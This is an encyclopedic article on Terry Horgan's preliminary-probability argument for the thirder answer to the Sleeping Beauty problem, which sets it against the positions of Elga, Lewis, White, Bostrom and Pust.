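# Horgan's "Sleeping Beauty Awakened": the preliminary-probability argument for one third

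## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the dispute over new evidence

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology about how confident a woman should be that a coin landed heads when she has just woken up, does not know what day it is, and knows that the coin determines how many times she wakes. Most philosophers who have written on it answer either one half or one third. In *Sleeping Beauty Awakened*, Terry Horgan (2004) defended one third on grounds that the answer's best-known defender had rejected. He held that Beauty learns something when she wakes, and that ordinary probabilistic reasoning from what she learns lowers her confidence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3.

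The Sleeping Beauty problem began with examples that Arnold Zuboff devised in unpublished work and Robert Stalnaker named. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included a version in a paper on decisions with imperfect memory, giving reasons for two different answers without choosing between them. Philosophers began to discuss the problem widely after Adam Elga (2000) argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, a five-page paper in *Analysis*. In 2017 the mathematician Peter Winkler estimated in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* that there were about a hundred articles on it.

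### The experiment

On Sunday, researchers explain the whole procedure to Beauty, who believes them and reasons perfectly. They put her to sleep, wake her briefly on Monday, and then put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands heads, she sleeps until Wednesday, when the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of the Monday waking with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her the day, and a Tuesday waking would feel exactly like a Monday one. When she wakes on Monday, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

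Elga pointed out that the problem arises as long as Beauty believes the researchers' description of the set-up, so it matters little whether the drug is realistic.

The timing of the coin toss also seems to matter little. In some versions the researchers toss the coin before the Monday waking, and in others afterwards. Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, reported that most of those who had discussed it, himself included, think the timing makes no difference. Beauty wakes on Monday however the coin lands, so the researchers don't need the result until Monday night.

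*Halfers* argue that Beauty's confidence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no reason to change her mind. *Thirders*, who answer 1/3, can appeal to a long series of such experiments. In Winkler's version, the researchers run the experiment 100 times and Beauty wakes about 150 times, about 50 of them after heads. On any one waking, then, she should think there is a one in three chance that the coin landed heads. Halfers reply that she should count tosses, not wakings, and half the tosses land heads. Neither argument is likely to persuade the other side, since each takes for granted what Beauty should count.

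### Credence, conditionalization and self-locating statements

A *credence* is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 1/2 in rain.

*Conditionalization* is the standard Bayesian rule for changing credences in response to evidence. On learning E, one's new credence in any statement A should equal one's old credence in A given E, written P(A | E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Suppose a woman has lost her keys, and her credence is 1/2 that they are in her coat, 1/3 that they are in the kitchen and 1/6 that they are in the car. She searches the coat and finds nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule, she first sets her credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest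 by a common factor until they sum to 1. Her credence rises to 2/3 for the kitchen and 1/3 for the car, so the kitchen is still twice as likely as the car.

Much of the dispute over Beauty stems from one consequence of the rule. If the woman had been certain all along that the coat was empty, searching it would have ruled out nothing, and her credences would not have changed.

A *self-locating statement* is a statement about who, where or when one is, such as "today is Monday". The usual example comes from the philosopher John Perry and is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realizes that he is that shopper. He believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stops and sees to his own cart only when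 he comes to believe "I am making a mess".

Statements of this kind fit badly with conditionalization. At 11:30 a professor may be certain that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later she should have dropped that belief, but conditionalization never lowers a certainty. The rule is suited to learning about facts that don't change, but the time that "now" refers to keeps changing. According to the same encyclopedia entry, there was general agreement by 2022 that Bayesian updating rules need to be amended or supplemented to handle self-locating beliefs, but no agreement on how. Beauty is in the professor's position, because on Sunday she is certain that today is Sunday, and when she wakes she knows only that today is Monday or Tuesday.

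### Elga's argument for one third

When Beauty wakes, Elga observed, she is certain that she is in one of three predicaments:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Beauty is in H1 exactly when the coin lands heads, so her credence in H1 is the answer to the problem. Elga compared the predicaments two at a time.

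He took the two tails predicaments first. Suppose that Beauty, on waking, were to learn that the coin landed tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2 and would have nothing to tell her which. The two feel the same from the inside. They also belong to the same possible world, that is, the same complete way for things to be, and differ only in where Beauty is within it. Even a very cautious principle of indifference, Elga argued, requires her to divide her credence equally between them:

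P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), and therefore P(T1) = P(T2).

Next he compared the two Monday predicaments, and here the timing of the toss comes in. Since it makes no difference, let the researchers toss the coin on Monday night and let Beauty know this. Suppose that on waking she were to learn that it is Monday. Her credence in H1 would then simply be her credence that a fair coin, which nobody has yet tossed, will land heads. Elga held that this ought to be 1/2, and that the researchers' plans for Tuesday have no bearing on it:

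P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1).

The three credences are equal and must sum to 1, so each is 1/3. The argument rests on two judgments about what credences Beauty should have if she learned a little more, and on the assumption that she would reach those credences by conditionalizing. It doesn't depend on betting or on repeating the experiment many times.

### Lewis's reply and the two kinds of halfer

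David Lewis replied to Elga in *Analysis* in 2001. He accepted the comparison of the tails predicaments and agreed that Beauty should divide her credence equally between T1 and T2. But he held that only new relevant evidence can give someone reason to change a credence. When Beauty wakes, she learns that she is in H1, T1 or T2, and Lewis denied that this has any bearing on how the coin lands. Her credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, so he concluded that it should still be 1/2 when she wakes on Monday. That leaves 1/4 each for T1 and T2.

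If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she can rule out T2, which leaves H1 at 1/2 and T1 at 1/4. When she scales these up to sum to 1, they become 2/3 and 1/3. If the researchers have not yet tossed the coin, Beauty now thinks heads is twice as likely as tails, even though she knows the coin is fair. Karlander and Spectre note in *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday* that Lewis saw this consequence and did not think it unacceptable. Many others do find it unacceptable. Ackermans (2026) calls it "a bitter pill to swallow" in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*.

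A halfer cannot easily adjust the numbers so that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. If she conditionalizes on its being Monday, her new credence in heads is her old credence in heads divided by her old credence in Monday, because heads guarantees that it is Monday. Karlander and Spectre conclude that the result is 1/2 only if she began with Monday exactly twice as probable as heads. Thirders meet this condition, with 2/3 for Monday and 1/3 for heads. A halfer could meet it only by having Beauty wake up certain that it is Monday.

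Halfers who follow Lewis are called *Lewisian halfers*. *Double halfers* agree with him that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, but they think it should stay at 1/2, not rise to 2/3, when she hears that it is Monday. Most of them must therefore deny that she should conditionalize on the news in the usual way, and they have offered several different reasons for this.

| Camp | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday |
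|---|---|---|
| Thirders | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfers | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Winkler gives a more everyday example on which the camps disagree. In trials of a new sleeping pill, half the subjects slept through the night. The other half woke once in the dark, went back to sleep, and woke in the morning with no memory of it. Charlie takes the pill and wakes in a room with blackout shades, unable to tell whether it is morning. A thirder thinks his credence that the pill worked should be 1/3, rising to 1/2 if he raises the shades and sees the sun, and dropping to zero if he sees darkness. A double halfer thinks it should start at 1/2 and stay there if he sees the sun. On Lewis's view, seeing the sun should raise it from 1/2 to 2/3. Winkler asks whether Charlie, if he badly wants the pill to have worked, would be glad to see daylight. Most people would probably say yes,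 which counts against the double halfer, though hardly decisively.

By Ackermans's count, most published positions are thirder. This gives some indication of what specialists think, but it is a poor guide to the merits, because journals are less likely to publish a paper that repeats a received view than one that attacks it.

The Sleeping Beauty problem also belongs to a wider family of questions about what people may infer from their own existence or their place among observers. Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) discusses two general rules that recur in the literature on these questions. One is the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which one should reason as if randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in one's reference class, the set of observers one counts as relevantly like oneself. A variant replaces observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches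 of an observer's experience. The review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* presents the SSA as Bostrom's replacement for earlier, muddier "anthropic principles".

The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers, or observer-moments, exist. If two hypotheses are otherwise equally likely, but the first implies twice as many observers in one's own situation as the second, the first gets twice the credence. Bostrom argued against SIA.

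### A change of credence without new evidence

Elga acknowledged an awkward feature of his answer. He held that Beauty's credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, yet he agreed with the halfers that she receives no new information. She was already certain on Sunday that she would wake on Monday, and she may even have known exactly what she would see and hear. Nothing has gone wrong with her mind either, since the researchers do not give her the drug until after the first waking.

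According to Elga, the fall is justified because Beauty's position in time becomes relevant to whether the coin lands heads. On Sunday it was irrelevant, since even if she had been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, her credence in heads would have been 1/2 on either supposition. On Monday it is relevant, since her credence in heads is 1/2 given that today is Monday and 0 given that today is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of these two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

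The arithmetic is right, but it describes Beauty's new state of mind better than it explains why she is entitled to it. Karlander and Spectre press this complaint by formulating a principle that a person has warrant to change a credence only on receiving new relevant evidence, which for them includes discovering a mistake in one's own thinking. If Elga is right, this principle is false, and so is the idea that people should proportion their beliefs to their evidence. They add that Frank Arntzenius and Ruth Weintraub had already found Elga's explanation unsatisfactory.

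Elga himself noted that the one-third answer also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*. The principle implies that someone who is certain she will have a particular credence tomorrow, with no new information and no mental mishap in between, should have that credence today. On Sunday, a thirder Beauty is certain that on Monday her credence in heads will be 1/3, yet her Sunday credence is rightly 1/2. Elga concluded that the principle fails.

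Winkler finds such failures fairly ordinary. He describes a man named Fred, whose town sounds a siren at seven in the morning when snow closes the schools. Fred wakes well before seven, without a clock, and thinks a snow day is as likely as not. As he lies there in silence, his confidence in a snow day falls, because seven o'clock may already have passed. He can tell in advance that he will be less confident at 6:59 than he is now, even though no drug has affected his memory. But the example gives Elga doubtful support, because Fred's confidence falls in response to evidence. He has heard no siren, and for all he knows it is already past seven.

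Part of the trouble may lie in the word "information", which Elga restricted in a footnote to evidence that rules out possible worlds. Beauty wakes at least once whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her waking rules out neither kind of world and can't count as new information on this definition. The definition still allows that Beauty learns something self-locating, about *today*, that bears on the coin, but Elga did not make that argument. Horgan, like Karlander and Spectre, reads him as denying that she gains any relevant information.

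Thirders have been divided over this ever since. Winkler lists Christopher Hitchcock and Bradley Monton among those who side with Elga. He puts Arntzenius and Cian Dorr on the other side, though Horgan thought neither had been explicit about it.

Two consecutive papers in the January 2004 issue of *Analysis* argued that Beauty gains new evidence when she wakes. The first, Ruth Weintraub's three-page *Sleeping Beauty* (2004), gave the familiar argument for 1/3, that there are two tails-wakings for every heads-waking. Weintraub then attacked the halfers' premise that Beauty has received no new information, arguing that she has learned that she is now awake. In the second paper, Horgan also held that Beauty gains evidence about the present day, and he set out to show, using ordinary conditional probabilities, how that evidence lowers her credence in heads to 1/3.

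## Horgan's argument, step by step

When Beauty wakes, she can truthfully say "I am awakened today by the experimenters". According to Horgan, this is new information relevant to how the coin landed. What she knew on Sunday allowed for a Tuesday on which the coin has landed heads and she sleeps all day. Once she is awake, she knows that today is not that day. But she can't conditionalize her Sunday credences on this information, because on Sunday "today" meant Sunday.

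### From four possibilities to three

Horgan restated the 2004 derivation in his 2007 paper. Beauty first sets aside part of what she knows. She ignores the fact that the researchers have woken her today. She must also ignore the fact that she is awake now, since that alone would rule out a Tuesday after heads, and for the same reason she should ignore whatever she can see and hear in the room. She keeps everything else, including the rules of the experiment, the fairness of the coin, and the fact that today is either Monday or Tuesday.

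Given that reduced information, there are four possibilities, and she assigns each a *preliminary probability* of 1/4. A preliminary probability is a statement's probability given only part of one's present information. Horgan writes it P_ to distinguish it from P, the probability given everything Beauty knows. She never believes there is a one in four chance that she is asleep on Tuesday.

She then takes her waking into account. It rules out heads-and-Tuesday, and she scales up the other three possibilities until they sum to 1.

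| Possibility | Preliminary probability | Do the researchers wake her today? | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Heads and Tuesday | 1/4 | No | 0 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |

The preliminary probability that the researchers wake her today is 3/4, so the updated probability of heads-and-Monday is (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3. That is the only remaining case in which the coin landed heads, so P(heads) = 1/3.

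One can also compare how likely the evidence is on heads and on tails. The chance that the researchers wake her today is 1/2 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The evidence is therefore twice as likely on tails, so even odds become two to one for tails.

### What supports the quarters

The argument depends on the four probabilities of 1/4, because everything after them is arithmetic. In his restatement, Horgan gives them without much defence. Ackermans derives the same four numbers from three assumptions, in an argument for 1/3 that has a similar mathematical structure but concerns a Beauty who dreams before she wakes. The coin is fair, so heads gets 1/2. Nothing favours one day over the other, so Monday gets 1/2. The coin and the day are independent, so Beauty can multiply their probabilities. Independence fits Horgan's case well, because the coin affects only whether the researchers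 wake Beauty on Tuesday, and she has set aside the fact that they have woken her.

It is less obvious that Beauty is entitled to keep the information that today is Monday or Tuesday, since she might know this only because the researchers have just woken her. The argument works without it, though. Schwarz's *Terry Horgan on Sleeping Beauty* describes a version from a workshop in which Beauty begins without knowing how much time has passed, so it might be Wednesday. Adding Wednesday gives her six possibilities at 1/6 each. On Wednesday the experiment is over and she wakes by herself, so learning that the researchers have woken her rules out both Wednesday possibilities and heads-and-Tuesday. The other three again get 1/3 each.

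A formula in Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, isolates the assumption on which the answer depends. Let α be the preliminary probability that today is Monday, given heads. After Beauty takes her waking into account,

P(heads) = α / (1 + α).

If α is 1/2, as Horgan holds, the answer is 1/3. If α is 1, so that heads-and-Tuesday has no preliminary probability, the answer is 1/2. The split between the two days after tails does not appear in the formula, because the researchers wake Beauty on both. Horgan therefore needs an even split after heads to get exactly 1/3, but any α below 1 is enough to refute the halfers, because it makes the probability of heads less than 1/2. This is why his critic Joel Pust attacked the preliminary probability of 1/4 that Horgan gives heads-and-Tuesday, arguing that it should be zero. In *Horgan on sleeping beauty* (2008), Pust nevertheless acknowledged that no one had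 explained more clearly than Horgan why Beauty might have evidence against heads.

### A Bayesian thirder who is not a Bayesian

Horgan calls this procedure *synchronic updating* because Beauty assigns the preliminary probabilities and conditionalizes them at the same time. In the more familiar *diachronic updating*, one conditionalizes earlier credences on what one has learned since.

Horgan regards ordinary conditionalization as a special case. Suppose a woman has lost her keys and finds her coat empty. She could set aside the empty coat, ask how probable each hiding place is on the rest of her information, and then take the coat into account. Her preliminary probabilities would be the credences she held before she searched. Beauty has no matching earlier credences, because on Sunday she knew what day it was, and the question of whether "today" is Monday or Tuesday arises only after she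 wakes. In *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan and Mahtani (2013) later called a broader rule that covers such cases "generalized conditionalization".

Horgan calls his position "Bayesian thirdism" to distinguish it from Elga's, on which no new evidence prompts the change in credence. The label doesn't commit him to Bayesianism as a general philosophy, with its subjectivist account of what probabilities are and what makes beliefs rational, and he says he is "no fan" of that philosophy. *An objectivist argument for thirdism* (Arico, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2008), which Horgan wrote with fifteen others, lists him among the contributors to the debate who are not Bayesians. That paper argues for 1/3 from objective probabilities instead.

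### White's waking device

"I am awakened today" entails "I am awakened at least once during the experiment", but the reverse does not hold. On a Tuesday after heads, the second statement is true because Beauty woke on Monday, but the first is false because the researchers do not wake her that day. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so learning it again can't change her credence in heads. But learning that she is awakened today rules out the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads.

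White's (2006) challenge in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* depends on this difference. He replaced the researchers' reliable waking with a device that they switch on once after heads and twice after tails, and that has only a chance *c* of waking Beauty each time. If *c* is 1, this is the original problem. If *c* is lower, Beauty may sleep through the whole experiment, so even halfers agree that she learns something when she wakes. She is more likely to wake at least once after tails, because the device has two chances to wake her.

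Suppose *c* is 1/2. The chance that she wakes at least once is 1/2 after heads and 3/4 after tails, since both attempts fail only a quarter of the time. Updating on "at least once" gives

P(heads) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4) = (1/4) / (5/8) = 0.4.

The general formula is 1/(3 − *c*).

On Horgan's method, Beauty begins with the same four quarters and multiplies each by the chance that the device wakes her today. That leaves 1/8 for heads-and-Monday, nothing for heads-and-Tuesday, and 1/8 for each of the two tails cases:

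P(heads) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/3.

The value of *c* cancels out, so the answer is 1/3 however unreliable the device is.

| Chance *c* | Heads, updating on "at least once" | Heads, updating on "today" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| 1/10 | about 0.345 | 1/3 |
| Close to 0 | close to 1/3 | 1/3 |

White thought this constancy could not be right. The lower *c* is, the more a second attempt improves Beauty's relative chance of waking at least once, so her credence in heads should vary with *c*. He directed the objection at Elga and at Dorr and Arntzenius, and extended it to Horgan in a footnote.

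White made the point more vivid by setting *c* at 0.1 and having the researchers switch the device on once after heads but on 25 successive days after tails. Beauty then has a 10% chance of waking at least once after heads, and about a 93% chance after tails. He found it absurd that thirders should give the same answer here as they would if the device never failed.

Horgan replied that White updates on the weaker of two things Beauty has learned. She knows that she wakes at least once, but she also knows that the device has woken her today, and she should use her strongest relevant information. A less reliable device makes her waking today less likely by the same factor whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the odds of heads to tails stay the same.

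Horgan's reply also handles the 25-day case, although he did not discuss it. She might find herself on any of 25 days, so each combination of coin and day has a preliminary probability of 1/50. The device might wake her on only one of the heads days but on any of the tails days, so the probability of heads is 1/26 whatever the value of *c*. White's method gives 1/2 with a reliable device and a little under 1/10 when *c* is 0.1. Because the thirder's credence in heads is already as low as 1/26, it is hard to argue that the thirder has overlooked the evidence for tails.

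The reply succeeds as a defence. If "awakened today" is relevant evidence, White's calculation omits relevant evidence, and we should expect the constancy he objects to. But the reply gives halfers no new reason to grant that "awakened today" is relevant. White had considered that Beauty might learn something she would express as "I am awake now", and he thought it "difficult at best" to see how this could bear on the coin. Horgan thinks it does because heads-and-Tuesday had a preliminary probability of 1/4, which is the point in dispute.

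The reply is more effective against Elga. On Elga's view, Beauty in the original problem lowers her credence in heads to 1/3 without getting any relevant news. With an unreliable device, she gets news that favours tails but still ends at 1/3. Elga's followers have to explain why the extra evidence makes no difference. Horgan can explain both cases in the same way, which he counted as support for his kind of thirdism over Elga's.

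White's own method also has an awkward consequence. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake, but at each waking the researchers play one of a thousand tunes, chosen at random. She hears one and updates on the fact that she hears that tune at least once during the experiment. The chance of hearing it at any given waking is 1/1000, so White's formula applies with *c* = 1/1000 and gives heads a probability of about 0.3334. This is very close to the thirder's answer, even though the choice of tune has nothing to do with the coin. Dorr raises a difficulty of this kind in *A challenge for halfers*. Halfers can reply that the wakings in the original problem are exactly alike, though it would be strange if the answer to the problem depended so heavily on that detail.

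### Horgan's method and the anthropic rules

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the same answer as Horgan. It assigns tails twice the credence of heads because there are twice as many wakings after tails. SIA also gives heads 1/3 in White's version, since the expected number of wakings is 2*c* after tails and *c* after heads.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives different answers depending on the reference class. If the class contains only moments at which Beauty is awake, any sampled moment is a waking one whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If the class also contains the day on which she sleeps, she should reason as if today had been picked at random from Monday and Tuesday. The four combinations of coin and day then begin at 1/4 each, as in Horgan's derivation. The probability that she is awake on the picked day is 1/2 after heads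 and 1 after tails, so her credence in heads on waking is 1/3.

This comparison is an inference from the definition of SSA and doesn't appear in Horgan's 2007 paper. A defender of SSA could object that a day of dreamless sleep contains no observer-moments. In Milano's formula, this would mean setting α to 1 instead of 1/2.

The two routes to 1/3 give different results when hypotheses imply different total numbers of observers. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom 2007) argues that the reasoning behind the thirder answer resembles SIA and shares its faults. Its main example is set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed their search to two equally plausible theories. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother,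 because by SIA the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom considered this a strong reason to reject SIA.

Horgan's method probably does not lead to the same conclusion. It works for Beauty because she exists on Tuesday whether or not the researchers wake her, so her waking can rule out a day on which she would have been asleep. But on the smaller theory, the extra observers never exist. For the method to agree with SIA, the philosopher would have to set aside the fact that he exists and give some preliminary probability to his not existing. Horgan already allows possibilities that Beauty could never experience, so he might accept this one too, but nothing in his treatment of Beauty requires him to.

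Bostrom's case of Beauty and her double shows the problem on a smaller scale. The researchers wake Beauty only on Monday. If the coin lands tails, they create a second person and wake her on Tuesday in a state that feels exactly like Beauty's on Monday. Bostrom's extension of Elga's reasoning again gives heads a probability of 1/3.

Horgan's method gives no such clear answer. "Heads, and I am the double" is impossible under the rules, which Beauty keeps in mind, so her waking can't be what rules it out. She could still count the Tuesday on which the original Beauty sleeps. Suppose she divides the preliminary probability of each coin result evenly among the possible combinations of person and day. Heads then gives 1/4 each to Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday. Tails gives 1/6 each to Beauty on Monday, Beauty on Tuesday and the double on Tuesday. Once she rules out the two cases in which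 Beauty is asleep on Tuesday, the probability of heads is 3/7. Dividing the preliminary probability differently would give a different answer. Horgan did not publish these calculations, which are inferred from his method, but they suggest that one can accept his argument about Beauty without accepting SIA.

There is a precedent for treating the cases differently. Bostrom reports that Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, who also defend 1/3, distinguish between multiplying one person's wakings and multiplying persons. But he pointed out that this does not help if the researchers wake Beauty on a million further days after tails. The thirder probability of heads is then 1/1,000,002. Horgan's method gives the same figure, since Beauty has a sleeping day after heads for each extra waking after tails. Bostrom thought this would make her far too confident of tails, given that the coin is fair and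 nobody has yet tossed it. Horgan could answer that after heads she would be asleep on all but one of those days, so finding herself awake today would be remarkable.

### Bostrom's hybrid model

Bostrom agreed with Horgan that self-locating information can be evidence about the coin toss. He criticized Lewis for accepting "today is Monday" as such evidence while giving no reason why "I am now in the experiment" could not be. Yet Bostrom is a double halfer: he answers 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday.

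Bostrom's model divides the probability of tails between the two tails-wakings, so heads gets 1/2 and each tails-waking gets 1/4. This removes the bias towards hypotheses with more wakings. Bostrom leaves out heads-and-Tuesday because he counts only moments when Beauty is awake.

If Beauty conditionalized on its being Monday in the usual way, she would arrive at Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads. Bostrom tried to avoid this by listing her possible moments more finely. After heads, there is a Monday moment before she learns the day and another after. After tails, there are two such moments plus the Tuesday waking. When the researchers tell her that it is Monday, she learns that she is at one of the two *informed* Monday moments. Before they told her, she was certain she was at neither, so she had no credence conditional on being at one of them. According to Bostrom, she can therefore set her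 new credence in heads at 1/2 without violating conditionalization.

The difficulty is that almost any new evidence moves a person from an uninformed moment to an informed one. Bostrom held that this change is usually harmless. He treated Beauty's case as special because both rival answers have consequences he finds unacceptable. The 1/3 answer leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem. He argued against Lewis by imagining a bet on ten heads in a row, followed by a million days of waking if Beauty loses. On learning that it is Monday, a Lewisian Beauty would be about 99.8% confident of winning, although the chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand. These consequences are reasons to want a model like Bostrom's, but they don't explain why moving to an informed moment should matter here and not elsewhere.

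The model also makes Beauty's credence depend on how often the researchers run the experiment. If they run it twice, in successive weeks, and she can't tell which week it is, her credence that the coin landed heads in the current run is 5/12. As the number of runs grows, it approaches 1/3. Bostrom welcomed this, because in a long series about a third of the wakings that actually happen follow heads, whereas in a single run either all of them do or none. Horgan's method gives 1/3 for any number of runs. That seems more natural, since the second toss doesn't influence the first.

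## Pust's objection and Horgan's replies

Pust argued in 2008 that heads-and-Tuesday should have a preliminary probability of zero. He claimed that Horgan had neglected some facts about epistemic probability, which concerns what one should believe rather than the physical chance that a coin lands heads.

### Seven steps to zero

In *Sleeping Beauty*, a paper of 2024, Ackermans quotes Pust's argument in full. In paraphrase, it runs:

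1. An epistemic probability is the degree to which someone in some possible epistemic situation ought to believe a statement.
2. Anyone in any such situation ought to be certain of "I am conscious now".
3. So Beauty's preliminary probability for "I am conscious now" is 1.
4. Her preliminary probability is also 1 for "I am conscious now only if the experimenters awaken me today".
5. So her preliminary probability for "the experimenters awaken me today" is 1.
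6. Given that the experimenters awaken her today, the preliminary probability of heads-and-Tuesday is 0.
7. So the preliminary probability of heads-and-Tuesday is 0.

Steps 3, 5 and 7 follow from the others. Step 6 comes from the rules of the experiment, which Horgan lets Beauty keep in mind. So does step 4, provided she sleeps without dreaming. Step 4 is false in Ackermans's own version of the experiment, in which she dreams. The controversial premises are therefore steps 1 and 2.

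Step 2 is hard to resist, because anyone who wonders whether she is conscious can tell that she is. One might object that a woman in dreamless sleep still has beliefs, such as that Paris is in France, and that if she also had to be certain that she was conscious, she would have to be certain of something false. But she can't consider whether she is conscious while in that state, so it is doubtful that she ought to believe anything about it.

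Pust's objection depends mostly on step 1, which ties every probability to what some possible person should believe. Horgan asks Beauty to set aside the fact that she is awake and work out how probable heads-and-Tuesday is on the rest of her information. If step 1 is right, she can do this only if someone could have the rest of that information without being certain of being conscious, which step 2 rules out.

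If Pust's argument works, Beauty's preliminary probability that she is awake is already 1, so conditionalizing on being awake changes nothing. This would remove Horgan's reason for answering 1/3, but it wouldn't show that the answer is 1/2. Once heads-and-Tuesday has probability zero, the probabilities of the other three possibilities must sum to 1, and Pust's seven steps don't settle how to divide that total among them. If heads keeps its probability of 1/2, all of it goes to heads-and-Monday and the halfers are right. If Beauty gives the three possibilities equal probability, the probability of heads is 1/3.

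### Support without a believer

Horgan (2008), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, replied that it doesn't matter whether Beauty could be in such a situation. On his account, a preliminary probability measures how strongly part of her information supports a statement. That part supports heads-and-Tuesday to degree 1/4, even if nobody could ever have only that information.

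This amounts to rejecting step 1, and there is some reason to do so. "Nobody is conscious now" entails "Beauty is not conscious now", although nobody could have the first statement as evidence. If entailment doesn't require a possible believer, perhaps weaker kinds of support don't either. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, defends this view in general terms and treats entailment as the limiting case, in which one statement supports another to degree 1.

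Horgan conceded little in his 2008 reply. In 2007 he had already described the preliminary probabilities as ones that the four possibilities have "relative to a certain proper subset" of Beauty's information. He had also pointed out that if it were Tuesday after heads, she would be asleep and not thinking about the problem. In the reply, he added an account of what kind of quantity the preliminary probability of 1/4 is.

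The account relies on degrees of support, which many philosophers doubt exist. Frank Ramsey complained in 1926 that he could find no such relation even between statements as simple as "a is red" and "b is red". Climenhaga answers that support may be real without being a matter of pure logic, and that we should accept it if we need it to explain why ordinary reasoning is sound.

Degrees of support must also bear on what people should believe. Climenhaga suggests, as a first approximation, that if B supports A to degree r, then someone whose evidence is B ought to have credence r in A. This principle fits Horgan's argument. Nobody has the reduced information as her total evidence, so the principle does not require anyone to adopt the preliminary probability of 1/4 as her credence. Beauty has the full information, which supports heads to degree 1/3, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

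### The problem of old evidence

Others besides Horgan need to ask what a known fact would support if it were set aside. On the usual Bayesian account, E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). If someone is already certain of E, the two are equal, so a fact she already knows can't support anything. Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, known as the *problem of old evidence*, in 1980. The standard example, which Mayo (2017) repeats in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, is the slow shift in the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun. Astronomers had long known that this shift did not fit Newton's theory when Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted it, and most people still count it as evidence for Einstein's theory.

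Climenhaga gives a simpler case. Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. Only then does he learn that someone had tossed a coin to choose between two urns, one with two black balls and one white, the other with one black and two white. How probable is it that he has the mostly white urn? He should reason that

P(mostly white | white ball) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3.

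The 2/3 and 1/3 on the right are the probabilities of drawing a white ball from each urn. According to Climenhaga, they are degrees of support, which don't depend on when anyone learned what. They can't be Clark's present credences, because he already knows that the ball was white, and if he put 1 in both places, his credence would stay at 1/2. They can't be his earlier credences either, because he had never thought about the two urns before he drew the ball.

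Clark sets aside something he knows, works out the probabilities without it, and then takes it into account, as Horgan asks Beauty to do. Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, had already argued that Bayesians need both notions, and that they run into the problem of old evidence by using one notion for both purposes. So Horgan's distinction is useful beyond the Sleeping Beauty problem.

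Clark's case doesn't refute Pust. Step 1 requires only that someone could be in the relevant situation, and someone could hear about the two urns before drawing a ball. Climenhaga therefore adds the case of Ernest, who was pulled from an urn as a newborn, already holding a white ball, before he had any credences. Ernest has never been without this evidence, yet he should reason just as Clark does. But another person could lack it, and a counterexample to step 1 would need evidence that nobody could lack. Climenhaga argues that degrees of support are needed for such evidence too. If he is right, step 1 fails for the kind of evidence that Pust describes in step 2.

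Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, adds to the case a bystander who knows the rules and stays awake on both days, but can't tell which day it is. When he sees Beauty wake, he gains evidence against heads, since after heads he might have found her asleep. Pust's argument doesn't apply to him, because he is conscious either way. Beauty knows the same fact, and Russell thinks it should count for her in the same way.

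If Beauty had stayed asleep, the bystander would have noticed and she would not. Russell accepts this difference but denies that it matters. He imagines someone who wants evidence that he is popular but would rather not hear that he isn't. This person asks a friend who knows the truth to wake him in the night only if he is popular. If he finds himself awake, he has good evidence of his popularity, even though he could never have found himself asleep.

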